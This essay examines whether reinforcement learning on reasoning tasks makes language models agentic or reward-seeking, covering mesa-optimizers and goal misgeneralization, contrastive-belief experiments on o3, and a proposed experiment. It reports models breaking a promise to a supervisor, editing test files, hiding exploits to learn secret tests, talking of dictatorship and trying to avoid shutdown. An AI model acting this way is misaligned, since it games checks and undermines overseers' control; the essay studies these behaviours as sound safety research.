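After o1 appeared in September 2024, several writers argued that its training pushes models towards agency. No single author sets out the whole argument in this form, but it has four premises:

1. The reward favours any pattern of tokens that makes a correct answer more likely.
2. Hard problems require planning and persistence, so training makes these habits common.
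3. The habits are general and carry over to other tasks.
4. A system with general habits of seeking success is an agent.

Each premise is plausible in some form, but the best-supported form is often too weak to justify the next step in the argument.

### Rewarding whatever works

The first premise comes from Demski's *o1 is a bad idea* (2024), which argues that o1's training "rewards any pattern which results in better answers". These patterns include better reasoning, but also odd phrases that happen to steer the model's next tokens in a useful direction for reasons no reader could see. In principle, the model could develop a private language. Demski adds that rewarding a readable chain of thought would not prevent this, because readable text can still contain patterns that people don't notice.

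R1-Zero's training fits this description well, since the reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. But a pattern has to appear in a sample before the reward can strengthen it. R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million answers during training (10,400 steps of 512 answers each). A strategy used once in a million answers would have appeared about five times, and one used once in a billion would almost certainly never have appeared. Training can still reach a rare strategy through more common ones that resemble it, if each of them also raises the reward.

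Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* accepts the premise that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, but rejects the conclusion, which people often draw, that the trained system must therefore want reward. If a trainer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the update strengthens the parts of its network that recognise rubbish and move the arm. None of those parts needs to represent the reward. R1-Zero is a clear case, because its scores went to the training algorithm and the model never saw them while it was writing. The premise implies that the model has habits that used to earn reward.

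Thinking about the grader could still be one of those habits. Pretraining text contains many descriptions of exams, answer keys and software tests, so a model may be able to guess how someone will check its work. A program written to suit the likely tests passes more often than one written without considering them. Turner's argument shows that reward-seeking isn't automatic, but a particular course of training could still produce it. This is more plausible when the tasks are varied, because a high score may be the only result they have in common.

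### Searching for an answer and steering a world

*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* argues that reinforcement learning explicitly trains models to plan ahead because early tokens get credit for later rewards. OpenAI's *o1 system card* also describes models that learn through training to "try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes".

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, calls such habits components of "going hard". In his comparison, an organisation that constantly checks its work for errors goes harder than one where people put in their eight hours, congratulate themselves and go home.

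A model can get credit for the later results of a step without foreseeing them. For example, it could learn to start with method A as a fixed habit for problems of a certain type. Bengio and colleagues call this implicit planning, as when a chess network proposes a move at once without comparing lines of play. But long chains of thought also contain explicit planning, in which the model writes down an approach, tests it and drops it if it fails. Reasoning RL therefore very likely encourages some kind of planning.

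The kind of optimisation matters, because searching for an answer differs from steering an environment. In the 2019 essay *Selection vs Control*, Demski distinguishes two kinds. A selection process can try candidates, score them and discard the bad ones. A control process, such as a thermostat or a missile guidance system, acts on its actual surroundings and can't undo its choices.

A task with irreversible steps can be much harder than one that allows retries. Suppose a solver can recognise a correct solution, and each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability 0.2. The chance of solving the problem within ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Now suppose an agent has to take ten irreversible steps, each of which independently succeeds with probability 0.8. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, even though each step is four times as likely to succeed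 as one of the solver's attempts.

A closed-book question calls almost entirely for selection, because the model can abandon a line of reasoning, losing only the tokens it used, and only the final answer is irrevocable. Soares connects wanting with success in a large, surprising world where events keep disrupting plans, and a system has to work out what went wrong and return to pursuing its target. Reasoning RL gives a model practice at recovering from its own errors, but none at handling events it did not cause.

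Selection and control can be combined, though. A chess program selects moves by examining positions that never occur on the board, and it controls the game by playing the moves it selects. Training that improves selection can therefore improve part of a controller. This supports the weaker claim that reasoning RL provides parts an agent could use, but it doesn't establish whether the training also makes a model tend to keep pursuing a target.

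### How far persistence carries over

Yudkowsky thinks that a model that learns to solve hard problems also learns to pursue goals. He argues that no equally simple version of o1 would answer hard questions by trying, reflecting and trying again, yet not try to get past a software fault. He cites a hacking exercise in which o1 did get past one. *The Road to Wanting* argues that training on many different problems should favour general methods over memorised ones, much as a driver who has to make many different trips is better served by learning the street map than by memorising the turns between two places.

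The scoring rule also encourages persistence. With an answer key, a wrong answer and no answer both earn zero, so a model with a 2% chance of being right does better by guessing than by giving up. Developers could easily change this by subtracting a point for each wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right would then earn 2p − 1 on average, and the model would do better to abstain whenever p was below one half. Developers could also reward a model for reporting that a task is broken. Tenacity in a model trained on an answer key is therefore partly a result of the developer's scoring rule, not an unavoidable side effect of intelligence.

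Yudkowsky's comparison with chess supports the same conclusion. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, tries to keep every pawn, and Yudkowsky argues that a version that gave pawns away when its win was secure would be no simpler to build. But AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, did something similar without anyone designing it to. In endgames it was certain to win, it sometimes let a lead of a point or two shrink to half a point, because its training rewarded winning regardless of the margin. It was still never careless about the win itself, which shows that a system can relentlessly pursue what its reward measures while ignoring everything else.

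Yudkowsky accepts that a developer might train o1 to avoid strange methods, and that the lesson might hold on problems similar to those in training. He predicts that companies will keep training beyond that point, because an easygoing AI that fails at hard problems is not the most profitable one. This argument about companies' incentives gives a reason to expect more tenacious models in future, but it does not establish that single-turn training makes a model tenacious about anything except answers.

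A commenter on *o1 is a bad idea*, discussing *instrumental convergence*, argued that the goals such training produces will be "more local and more focused around the training task". Instrumental convergence is the tendency of very different final goals to make the same intermediate steps useful, such as gaining resources or avoiding being switched off. Chess programs have been superhuman for decades and compete hard for material and space, but they have no goals outside the game.

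Demski replied that sparse feedback, as in chess, produces plenty of instrumental convergence, while dense feedback, as in preference training, produces almost none. In Demski's view, o1 moves language models closer to chess. Demski also thought that chess-like skill would be more worrying in a language model, because language models interact with the real world in many more ways.

The commenter doubted that sparse feedback would work well enough to matter, but turned out to mean rewards that arrive only after a year or more. Demski meant one reward for a complete formal proof or a finished text game. Sparse feedback in Demski's sense clearly works, since R1-Zero got only one score per response of up to 65,536 tokens and still improved greatly.

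Sparse feedback leaves room for intermediate goals, but the environment determines what they can be. A model answering a closed-book question cannot gain money or disable an off switch. The only resource it can acquire is more text to think in. R1-Zero's answers did grow longer, though a bias in the algorithm may explain part of this growth. The evidence from the training set-up therefore supports the commenter's view of what the goals are about. Demski's point about contact with the world applies more strongly once someone connects the model to outside systems.

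Another commenter in the same thread said that reinforcement learning for correct answers might remove the parts of human morality that get in the way of a good score, such as reluctance to make an answer look better than it is. Nothing in the training would push against the parts that don't affect the score. The commenter noted that a model would not be reinforced for proposing to cure cancer by killing everyone.

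### Goals that come with the prompt

Soares thinks that being able to solve long tasks is nearly the same as wanting things in the behavioural sense, because a system that keeps reaching difficult outcomes must be steering towards them, judged from the outside. If this kind of wanting is enough for agency, a reasoning model that solves many kinds of hard problems is some way towards being an agent.

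One reply is that the goal may come from the prompt. A capable model asked how to raise a town's bus fares with the least protest will look for ways to do that, and it will work just as hard to stop the increase if asked to do that instead. Either aim lasts only until the answer ends. Bengio and colleagues observe that even a language model with no training beyond pretraining can serve a goal written into its input, because it produces what a person with that goal would presumably have written.

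A system whose goal a user can change by editing a sentence is much less alarming than one whose goal nobody can see or alter, but Soares's definition covers both. A program could also prompt a model for the best next step every hour for six months. Together they would pursue a long-term outcome, although the model might aim only to give a good answer each time.

The symmetry test can help separate the model's goals from the user's. Suppose someone gives a model many pairs of equally difficult tasks, one to promote an outcome and one to prevent it. If the model does equally well at both, any preference in its plans comes from the prompt. If its plans to prevent the outcome are consistently worse, the difference comes from the model.

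Bengio and colleagues also argue that having a goal requires a persistent state to keep track of it. While R1-Zero is answering, the growing text serves as that state because it holds the question and the current plan. Only the weights persist between answers. They can hold a lasting tendency, such as giving right answers rather than wrong ones, but not the progress of a plan the model began in an earlier conversation. Such a model would have difficulty carrying out a long project by itself, but it could still have the same preference in every conversation.

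Something stays constant while the prompts change, and ordinary behaviour may not reveal what it is. A third commenter on Demski's essay imagined a model whose real goal was to satisfy users, except that it would write only "potato" when it saw a particular string of characters. Testing without that string would never expose the exception. Demski answered that for a model like GPT-4 the difference between honestly helping and trying to look helpful hardly matters, because the model isn't coherent enough to pursue either consistently, but thought this less true of o1. If so, training that makes a model more coherent also makes it more meaningful to ask what the model is aiming at.

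### Search learned inside the model

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term *mesa-optimizer* for a trained model that is itself an optimizer. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. The training algorithm is the base optimizer, and its objective is the base objective. The objective of the mesa-optimizer's own search, the mesa-objective, may differ from the base objective.

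*The Road to Wanting* draws the same distinction with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Its engineers wanted scientific fame and promotion, but Deep Blue searched through chess moves and did not pursue those goals. Soares uses human evolution as an example of the two objectives differing. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, but it produced people who want good meals and admiring friends, and who invented birth control.

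In R1-Zero's training, GRPO is the base optimizer and average reward is the base objective. The model seems to search. For example, it may propose a value for x, substitute it into an equation, find a contradiction and try another value. Much of this search happens in the written text rather than within a single pass through the network, so it fits the definition only if the text counts as part of the system. The criterion for success also comes from the question, so it changes from one question to the next.

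The danger that Hubinger and colleagues describe comes from an objective that persists from one situation to the next. Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so training only on such problems would give the same reward to a model that looks for the true answer, one that looks for the number in the answer key, and one that looks for a whole number below 1,000 that roughly fits. On a problem whose answer is 1,250, the third model would reject the correct answer. Bengio and colleagues call this failure *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system behaves as intended on the training examples but has learned a different goal from the one the developer had in mind.

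Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that advanced systems trained like today's could learn misaligned goals that carry over beyond their training. Their argument doesn't require the system to be an optimizer with a single objective. Soares expects a messy mix of aims that merely correlated with success in training. A model might also have no mesa-objective, only many useful habits, as the persistent wasp seems to have had. High scores on familiar problems are consistent with all these possibilities.

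### Three possible aims

If reasoning RL does give a model a goal, that goal could be to answer correctly, to get a high score from the grader, or to achieve something beyond the episode, such as high scores in later episodes, the preservation of its weights or some change in the world. The first two goals can be fully met once the model answers. In most training episodes all three goals lead to the same output, so telling them apart requires unusual cases where the outputs would differ.

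| What the model aims at | It notices that the key is wrong | A program can pass the tests without solving the problem | A wrong answer now would help it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | Gives the true answer | Solves the problem | Gives the correct answer |
| The grader's approval | Gives the answer in the key | Takes the shortcut if that is easier | Gives the answer that scores best now |
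| Something beyond the episode | Gives whichever answer helps later | Does whichever helps later | Gives the wrong answer |

When the answer key is free of errors and nothing can interfere with it, the reward does not push a model to aim for approval instead of correctness, because both aims lead to the same answers and receive the same advantages. But if 2% of the entries are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer earns 0.98 on average, while one that anticipates half of the errors and gives the key's answer in those cases earns 0.99. The pressure on a single faulty question can be strong. If one of eight answers matches the wrong key and the other seven are true, GRPO gives the matching answer an advantage of about +2.65 and each true answer about −0.38. This trains the model against the true answer on that question, though it can learn a general lesson only if the errors follow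 some pattern.

Single-turn training gives no reward advantage to aims that extend beyond the episode. A model that answers correctly only to avoid being retrained gets the same reward as one that simply aims to be right, so the reward favors neither motive. If the model starts giving wrong answers for some later benefit, GRPO makes those answers less likely. An aim beyond the episode would therefore have to come from something other than a reward advantage, perhaps from human drives learned in pretraining or from habits of pursuing success that generalize more widely than the training required. Grading a long series of connected tasks as one episode would change this, because accepting a worse early result for a better later one could then raise the total reward.

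## Experiments on what reinforcement learning makes models aim at

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model aims for its grader's approval or aims to do what was intended. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, gave models false beliefs about what their grader rewards.

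They call a model *reward-seeking* to the degree that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The definition includes models that value approval for its own sake and models that seek approval to protect some other aim, such as avoiding retraining. It excludes models that are merely repeating habits that used to earn reward.

### Giving a model false beliefs

Writing a new claim in the prompt is the easy way to change a model's beliefs, but it works badly here because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. The claims are false and often silly, for example that OpenAI's leaders insist on double quotation marks in code. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward this, though its choice would have made it look as if it cared about users.

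Højmark and colleagues instead used synthetic document fine-tuning, which further trains a model to predict the next token in texts written as though a claim were true. For each claim, they used about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, totaling about 10 million tokens. The documents describe only what somebody rewards or prefers, never how AI models behave, because the model could imitate a description of behavior.

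Teaching a model only what the grader prefers is still not enough to show whether it aims to please the grader. A Python programmer can build a list with a loop or with a single expression called a comprehension. If a model starts to write more comprehensions after learning that graders reward them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse European law, and used comprehensions.

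The solution was to set the grader against someone else. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the *grader gap* as

gap = rate(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − rate(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

Here f is a feature such as comprehensions, G is the grader, D is the other authority, and the rate is the share of outputs with the feature. The gap is zero for a model that ignores both authorities and negative for one that follows users.

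To check the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority every time. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The unmodified model already leaned that way, and this version had learned its role least well. Differences between the documents can also favour one authority. A change in the gap from one checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) to another is therefore better evidence than the size of any single gap.

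### How o3 changed during training

The team mainly studied a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each of four checkpoints, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three features of coding style and two directions of belief. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European regulation.

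Averaged over 14 coding tests, every gap involving the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps between the other authorities stayed flat or changed less, so the model had not just become more responsive to authority in general. The growth was clearest on short single-turn Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise. It was smaller and less certain on agentic programming exercises and on coding tasks with a moral dilemma.

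In the promise task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it can't finish the job without it. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while the leadership demands honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise. The last column gives the gap in log-odds, which are ln(R/(1 − R)) for a rate R. Højmark and colleagues use this scale for coding style because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to change.

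| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards finishing | Believes grader rewards honesty | Gap (points) | Gap (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.21 |

The odds of a broken promise were about twice as high under the first belief at the early checkpoint, and about 68 times as high at the late one.

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had read any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing, so the 87% is not the effect of a bad belief on an honest model. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it mostly keep its word. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents brought the rate well below its starting level, probably because both talk so much about honesty. The model's behaviour therefore came to depend more on the grader during training.

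A second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, also showed a small gap early and a large one late. A cruder measure showed less change between the early and late checkpoints. On tasks designed to bring out reward-seeking, they reasoned about the grader in 30% and 32% of transcripts, and their final actions targeted it in 39% to 42%. Reading the chain of thought would therefore have missed some of the cases in which a model acted on its beliefs about the grader.

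These results are relevant to the test in *Discovering Agents*, which is whether a system adapts when its actions have new effects. The late checkpoint adapted to a new account of what earns reward after being fine-tuned on documents containing that account. The fine-tuning changed its weights, but it received no new rewards, and the documents did not show it what to do.

### What kind of training o3 received

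The growing gap would be strong evidence that reasoning RL makes models reward-seeking if o3's run had consisted only of closed-book questions. But the paper's main text describes the run as focused on capabilities and doesn't break down its tasks. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o3 to use tools, so there is no good reason to assume that every episode had a single turn.

A transcript from the late checkpoint supports the same conclusion. In its reasoning about whether to break its promise, the model writes that its responses are usually graded on whether it calls "done" with the correct message and the tests pass. That describes a coding agent's task much better than a mathematics question. However, a model's remarks about its own training are weak evidence, and this remark came after fine-tuning on documents about graders.

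The trend also comes from one run of one model, whose ability and length of reasoning may have changed as training continued. Højmark and colleagues checked whether later checkpoints had just learned the documents better, or could recall them better because their chains of thought were longer, and found that neither adequately explained the result. This supports the view that training increased reward-seeking, but it doesn't show which tasks were responsible.

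In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such effect. Olmo 3's developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which come from checks such as answer keys and code tests. The result is evidence against any claim that such rewards always make a model reward-seeking, but it is hard to say how strong that evidence is, because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. They warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that it didn't learn from the documents.

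An earlier comparison makes it even harder to separate the effect of the reward from other causes. In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues released InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that tests models for behaviour such as evading shutdown or copying themselves. They compared models trained by direct reinforcement learning, of which o1 was the leading example, to models trained mainly on human preferences. In one case, a model told to make money tried to replicate itself. But o1 differs from an older chatbot in its data, safety training and length of reasoning as well as in its reward. Longer reasoning alone could produce more elaborate plans, including bad ones, without changing what the model aims at.

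### Models trained to cheat

Training that rewards cheating has a clearer effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had used RLVR to train gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks. The reward depended only on whether the solution passed the unit tests, and both models learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues then measured the grader gap for comprehensions in each model before and after this training, averaged over the three other authorities.

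| Model | Original (points) | After learning to cheat (points) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

The documents never mentioned test files, and editing tests has nothing to do with comprehensions. So gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned a general tendency to give weight to whatever the grader favors, rather than a specific trick. Kimi K2.5 changed much less, which fits Redwood's impression that it had internalized the training less. This result also shows that a model can learn to cheat on tests without becoming very sensitive to graders in other settings.

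This training used reinforcement learning with a fixed rule for the reward, as R1-Zero's did, but the models could change the files that determined their score. A model answering a closed-book question has no such files to edit, so the jump from 33 to 86 points applies to training in which models can alter their own grading.

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor et al., 2025) found that training models to cheat on small, harmless tasks could lead to broader misbehavior. The models were trained on about a thousand replies that exploited a stated scoring rule, such as code written only to pass the listed tests. Afterwards they preferred graders who knew less, and GPT-4.1 also talked about setting up a dictatorship and tried to avoid being shut down. But the training was supervised fine-tuning, so the models copied cheating already written for them, and a model may learn from such text what sort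 of character writes it. In reinforcement learning, the model has to find the cheat among its own attempts. Work from 2026 that trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b with reinforcement learning alone found cheating without a broad change of character.

These findings are compatible with the large grader gap in gpt-oss-120b, because a model's behavior can depend far more on a grader's preferences without the model favoring dictatorship. We can't learn much from either kind of experiment about a model trained on problems where the only outcomes are success and failure.

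### Strengthening what is already there

The starting model matters in all of these experiments. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) isolates the mechanism in a toy experiment, which used GRPO, R1-Zero's algorithm, to train a policy small enough to write out as a table of probabilities. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action. A separate trait never entered the reward but was set up to correlate with quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. If no output showed the trait, its frequency couldn't change.

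The experimenters predicted these changes with the Price equation, a result from evolutionary biology. Its central term is the covariance between a trait and success. For a trait that is present in a share p of answers, the covariance with reward is

p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ is the average reward of answers with the trait and r₀ that of answers without it. In the earlier example of two methods, this gives 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, the same as the expected gradient for starting with method A.

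The formula explains why rare habits grow slowly. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.001 at p = 0.001, so the same reward advantage has about 1/250 of the effect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) forecasts training runs with a similar equation, which combines how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning with its advantage under the reward. After one constant was fitted on a single run, the equation's forecasts of gains in individual parts of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs.

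In their equation, reward stops rising at a ceiling set by *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, this is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the 2% to 70%, the model appears to have gained a new ability when tested with one attempt, though before training it could almost always find the solution within 256 attempts.

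Yang Yue and colleagues used this measure in 2025 to argue that reasoning RL mostly sharpens abilities the base model already has. Their trained models solved more problems in a single attempt, but the base models solved more when given enough attempts. Mingjie Liu and colleagues replied that year in *ProRL* that much longer training on a varied set of tasks produced solutions the base model did not find within the number of attempts they allowed. Reasoning RL therefore sharpens existing abilities in many runs, but not necessarily in all of them.

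If sharpening also applies to aims, how much a model seeks reward after narrow training will depend heavily on how often it thought about graders before that training. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* makes the related point that strategies a model tries early can become more dominant as training continues, so the solution it reaches may depend on what it tried first. Two base models could therefore respond differently to the same mathematics problems and reward.

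### When thinking about the grader wins

*Physics of RL*, an essay from 2026, turns this reasoning into a model of when reward-seeking takes over. It sorts answers into those that involve reasoning about the grader and those that do not. The expected reward on a task is

E[R] = p·s + (1 − p)·l

where p is the probability of a reward-seeking answer, s is the average reward of such answers, and l is the average reward of the rest. The essay calls l the *local skill*, because it consists of methods that work on one kind of task and may not carry over to others.

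Training can change all three quantities. If each is a logistic function of a number that training adjusts, then following the gradient of expected reward moves their log-odds at these speeds:

- p at p(1 − p)(s − l)
- s at p·s(1 − s)
- l at (1 − p)·l(1 − l)

Each speed is also multiplied by a constant, its *learnability*, which measures how easily training changes that quantity. Because of the factors p and 1 − p in the last two lines, a skill improves faster the more often the model uses it.

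Suppose 1% of answers are reward-seeking, these succeed 50% of the time, the rest succeed 25% of the time, and every learnability is 1. The log-odds of reward-seeking then rise at 0.0099 × 0.25, or about 0.0025 per unit of time, while those of local skill rise at 0.99 × 0.1875, or about 0.186, which is 75 times as fast. After about five units of time, the other answers succeed as often as the reward-seeking ones, which still make up about 1% of the total. From then on, the reward-seeking answers succeed less often than the others and become rarer.

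Now suppose the model trains on 1,000 kinds of task at once, and that the habit of thinking about the grader transfers fully between tasks but skills do not transfer at all. Reward-seeking then grows 1,000 times as fast, at an initial rate of about 2.5, while local skill on each task improves no faster than before. Reward-seeking reaches half of all answers when local skill has risen only from 25% to about 27%.

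The crossover lies in between. If s stays at 50% and reward-seeking starts in 1% of answers, it can reach half of all answers before local skill catches up when there are more than about 160 kinds of task. If it starts in 0.1% of answers, the threshold is about 1,500 kinds, so reward-seeking that is ten times as rare at the start needs roughly ten times as many kinds of task. The simulations in *Physics of RL* show the same relation, which is nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes.

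These numbers aren't forecasts for a real model. The essay calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic, including that getting better at a task without thinking about the grader doesn't help the reward-seeking answers. A program written to please a grader usually also has to work, so coding skill helps there too. One reader objected that reward-seeking might depend on task skill in this way, and that a model would then do better to improve the skill and skip thinking about reward.

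Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, makes a similar prediction using a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team tested it on several training pipelines and models. It predicts that, for the same total compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

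In the toy model, holding compute fixed doesn't remove the effect. With a fixed budget and 1,000 kinds of task, each kind gets a thousandth of the training, so skill specific to that kind improves a thousand times more slowly. A habit that carries over completely between tasks still benefits from the whole budget, so it keeps its advantage for longer.

### The prediction for mathematics

The toy model predicts little reward-seeking on mathematics problems with an answer key, mainly because s − l is close to zero. In the earlier example of a key with 2% errors, anticipating half of the errors raised average reward by only 0.01. That is 1/25 of the difference in the case just worked through, so reward-seeking would start to grow proportionally more slowly.

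Transfer between problems supports the same conclusion. Skill at algebra carries over from one algebra problem to the next, so ten thousand such problems behave more like one kind of task than ten thousand. Another reader of *Physics of RL* noted that arithmetic, which has nothing to do with seeking reward, probably generalises well too. If arithmetic and reward-seeking transfer equally well, adding problems speeds up the learning of both equally and gives reward-seeking no extra advantage.

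The prediction is weaker where problems share a regularity that a model could exploit, such as AIME's whole-number answers below 1,000. A stuck model that reasons about what the examiners will accept is slightly more likely to guess correctly than one that answers with a fraction. The prediction also assumes that the base model seldom reasons about graders before training.

The number of turns has no separate role in either theory. Developers could train a model on single-turn problems in mathematics, programming, logic and formatting, each with a different grader, and the score might be all these tasks have in common. They could also train an agent for millions of turns on one board game. The argument from variety implies that the single-turn model would be more likely to become reward-seeking.

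Extra turns can still matter if they give a model more to gain from knowing about its grader. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, the evaluation group METR found that the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a secret set of tests. With only one submission, it would have had no later attempt in which to use what it learned. Højmark and colleagues recount that this behaviour gave the model the highest rate of detected cheating METR had recorded for a public model on that set-up. They also cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader lowered its reward in training, which suggests that thinking about the grader helped the model earn reward, at least in those environments.

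### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares copies of the same base model trained with equal compute, some on single-turn tasks and others on multi-turn tasks. Because variety matters so much in the toy model, a useful experiment would also have to vary it.

| | One kind of task | Many kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | Mathematics problems, answered by reasoning alone | Mathematics, code, logic and formatting, each answered in one reply |
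| Multi-turn | The same mathematics problems, with a Python interpreter | The same mixture, with tools and feedback between turns |

All four versions would use the same algorithm and, as far as possible, the same questions and answer keys. The models should not have access to the graders. Otherwise, the multi-turn versions could differ from the others only because they had found the test files. Another pair of runs could then let the models read the tests and measure the added effect.

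Equal compute is hard to arrange because the model uses compute to read a tool's output as well as to write its own text. The interpreter also makes many mathematics problems so easy that every answer in a group would be right, so the multi-turn version could get far fewer useful updates from the same compute. The experimenters would need problems of matched difficulty, and should compare the models at equal accuracy as well as at equal compute.

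Each version would need several runs, because training can reinforce behavior that first appeared by chance. Three runs of each of the four versions would give 12 trained models, or 13 with the base model. Testing the three pairings of grader, user and developer, with three style features and both directions of belief, would take 18 fine-tuned copies of each model, or 234 in all. With 300 answers from each copy, the margin of error on a change in one grader gap could be as large as 11 points. The 62-point change in o3's promise-breaking would be well above that margin, but the 13-point change in Kimi K2.5 would be only just above it.

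A small run might never produce enough reward-seeking answers to reinforce. *Physics of RL* suggests first fine-tuning the model to reason about reward more often. A small run could then test whether reinforcement learning strengthens the habit, but not whether the habit would have appeared without the fine-tuning. The experimenters should also include a model trained to cheat, such as Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b. If the documents failed to produce a large grader gap even in that model, a small gap in the mathematics models would be uninformative.

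The grader gap would not capture every aim that training might favour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motivations that fit training equally well, and that there is no special reason to expect it to emerge over the others. The gap also would not measure planning, since a model can write comprehensions out of habit, because graders like them, without planning beyond the next line of code. Researchers would also need to test for persistence and long-range planning.

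If the grader gap rose only in the multi-turn versions, interaction would be the likely cause, and reasoning RL on closed questions would look much safer in this respect. If it rose in both versions that had many kinds of task, that would support the argument from variety, and developers could not avoid the problem just by limiting training to one turn. A rise after training on single-turn mathematics alone would be the most surprising result, because reward-seeking has almost no advantage there in the toy model.

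## Whether a model trained to answer questions can work as an agent

Reasoning RL rewards a model for answering questions, and choosing an agent's next step can be posed as a question. A developer can therefore run the model as an agent with a scaffold that prompts it for the next step, carries out the answer, returns the result and prompts it again. The model can do this work without being trained for it, though it may do it well or badly.

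### A loop around the model

Suppose a shop owner has a file of sales and wants to know which month brought in the most money. The scaffold gives the model the task and the file's name, and invites it to write Python code. The exchange could go like this:

1. The model writes code to print the first lines of the file. The scaffold runs it and adds the output to the conversation. The columns are date, units and price.
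2. The model writes code to multiply units by price and add up the results for each month. Python returns an error because the prices contain pound signs.
3. The model adds a line that removes the signs. The new output puts March first, with £41,200.
4. The model writes "March" and no code, so the scaffold stops and passes on the answer.

The weights stay the same throughout. If x is the task, aₜ the model's output in turn t and oₜ the result that the scaffold adds, then

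aₜ ~ π(· | x, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

The policy π is the same one that answers single questions, and the only difference is that the prompt grows. But the model and scaffold together meet Franklin and Graesser's feedback condition, because each command affects what the model reads next. If the scaffold also had access to the shop's email and bank accounts, the same loop could order stock.

### Capacity, disposition and training signal

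The earlier training isn't agentic just because the model is easy to convert into an agent. ReAct produced agent loops by prompting in 2022, two years before o1. If ease of conversion were the test, pretraining on web pages would also count as agent training, and the label would no longer distinguish training methods.

Arguments about conversion often run together three properties:

- *A capacity to act when asked.* The model does well when a scaffold gives it a task and some tools.
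- *A disposition to act unasked.* The model takes steps that the task did not call for, such as trying a password it happened to find.
- *A training signal for acting.* During training, the reward depended on what the model's commands revealed or changed.

A model can have the capacity to act as an agent, a training signal for acting, or a disposition to act unasked without having the other two. R1 had no training signal for using tools, so anything it achieves in a loop shows capacity without that signal. Agentic RL could train a model to ask permission before every step, which would give it a strong training signal for acting but very little disposition to act unasked. A scaffold adds no training signal, because the results aren't used to update the model's weights.

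OpenAI's system card for o1 describes a security exercise in which the model got round a fault in the set-up in a way the testers had not planned. The model found the means itself, but the testers had set the goal, so the exercise is better evidence that the model can act as an agent than that it tends to act unasked. Seth Herd's point that rewarding answers lessens the usual worries applies to the training signal, not to the model's capacity to act, which a user can direct at almost anything.

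### R1 with a Python interpreter

An early test of R1 as an agent appeared in February 2025, about two weeks after the model's release. *DeepSeek-R1 agents with code actions* (2025) describes a quick experiment on part of GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants that often require web searches or calculations. R1 had no built-in way to call tools, so the experimenter pasted the tools into the prompt as Python code. R1 then wrote programs that called them, and a simple loop ran the programs and returned the results to the model.

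R1 answered 65.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 53.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading Anthropic model at the time. These percentages match 21 and 17 correct answers out of 32. If the subset was that small, R1's lead was four questions, or about one standard error of the difference. The result is good evidence that R1 could do the work, though only weak evidence that it was better at it than Claude.

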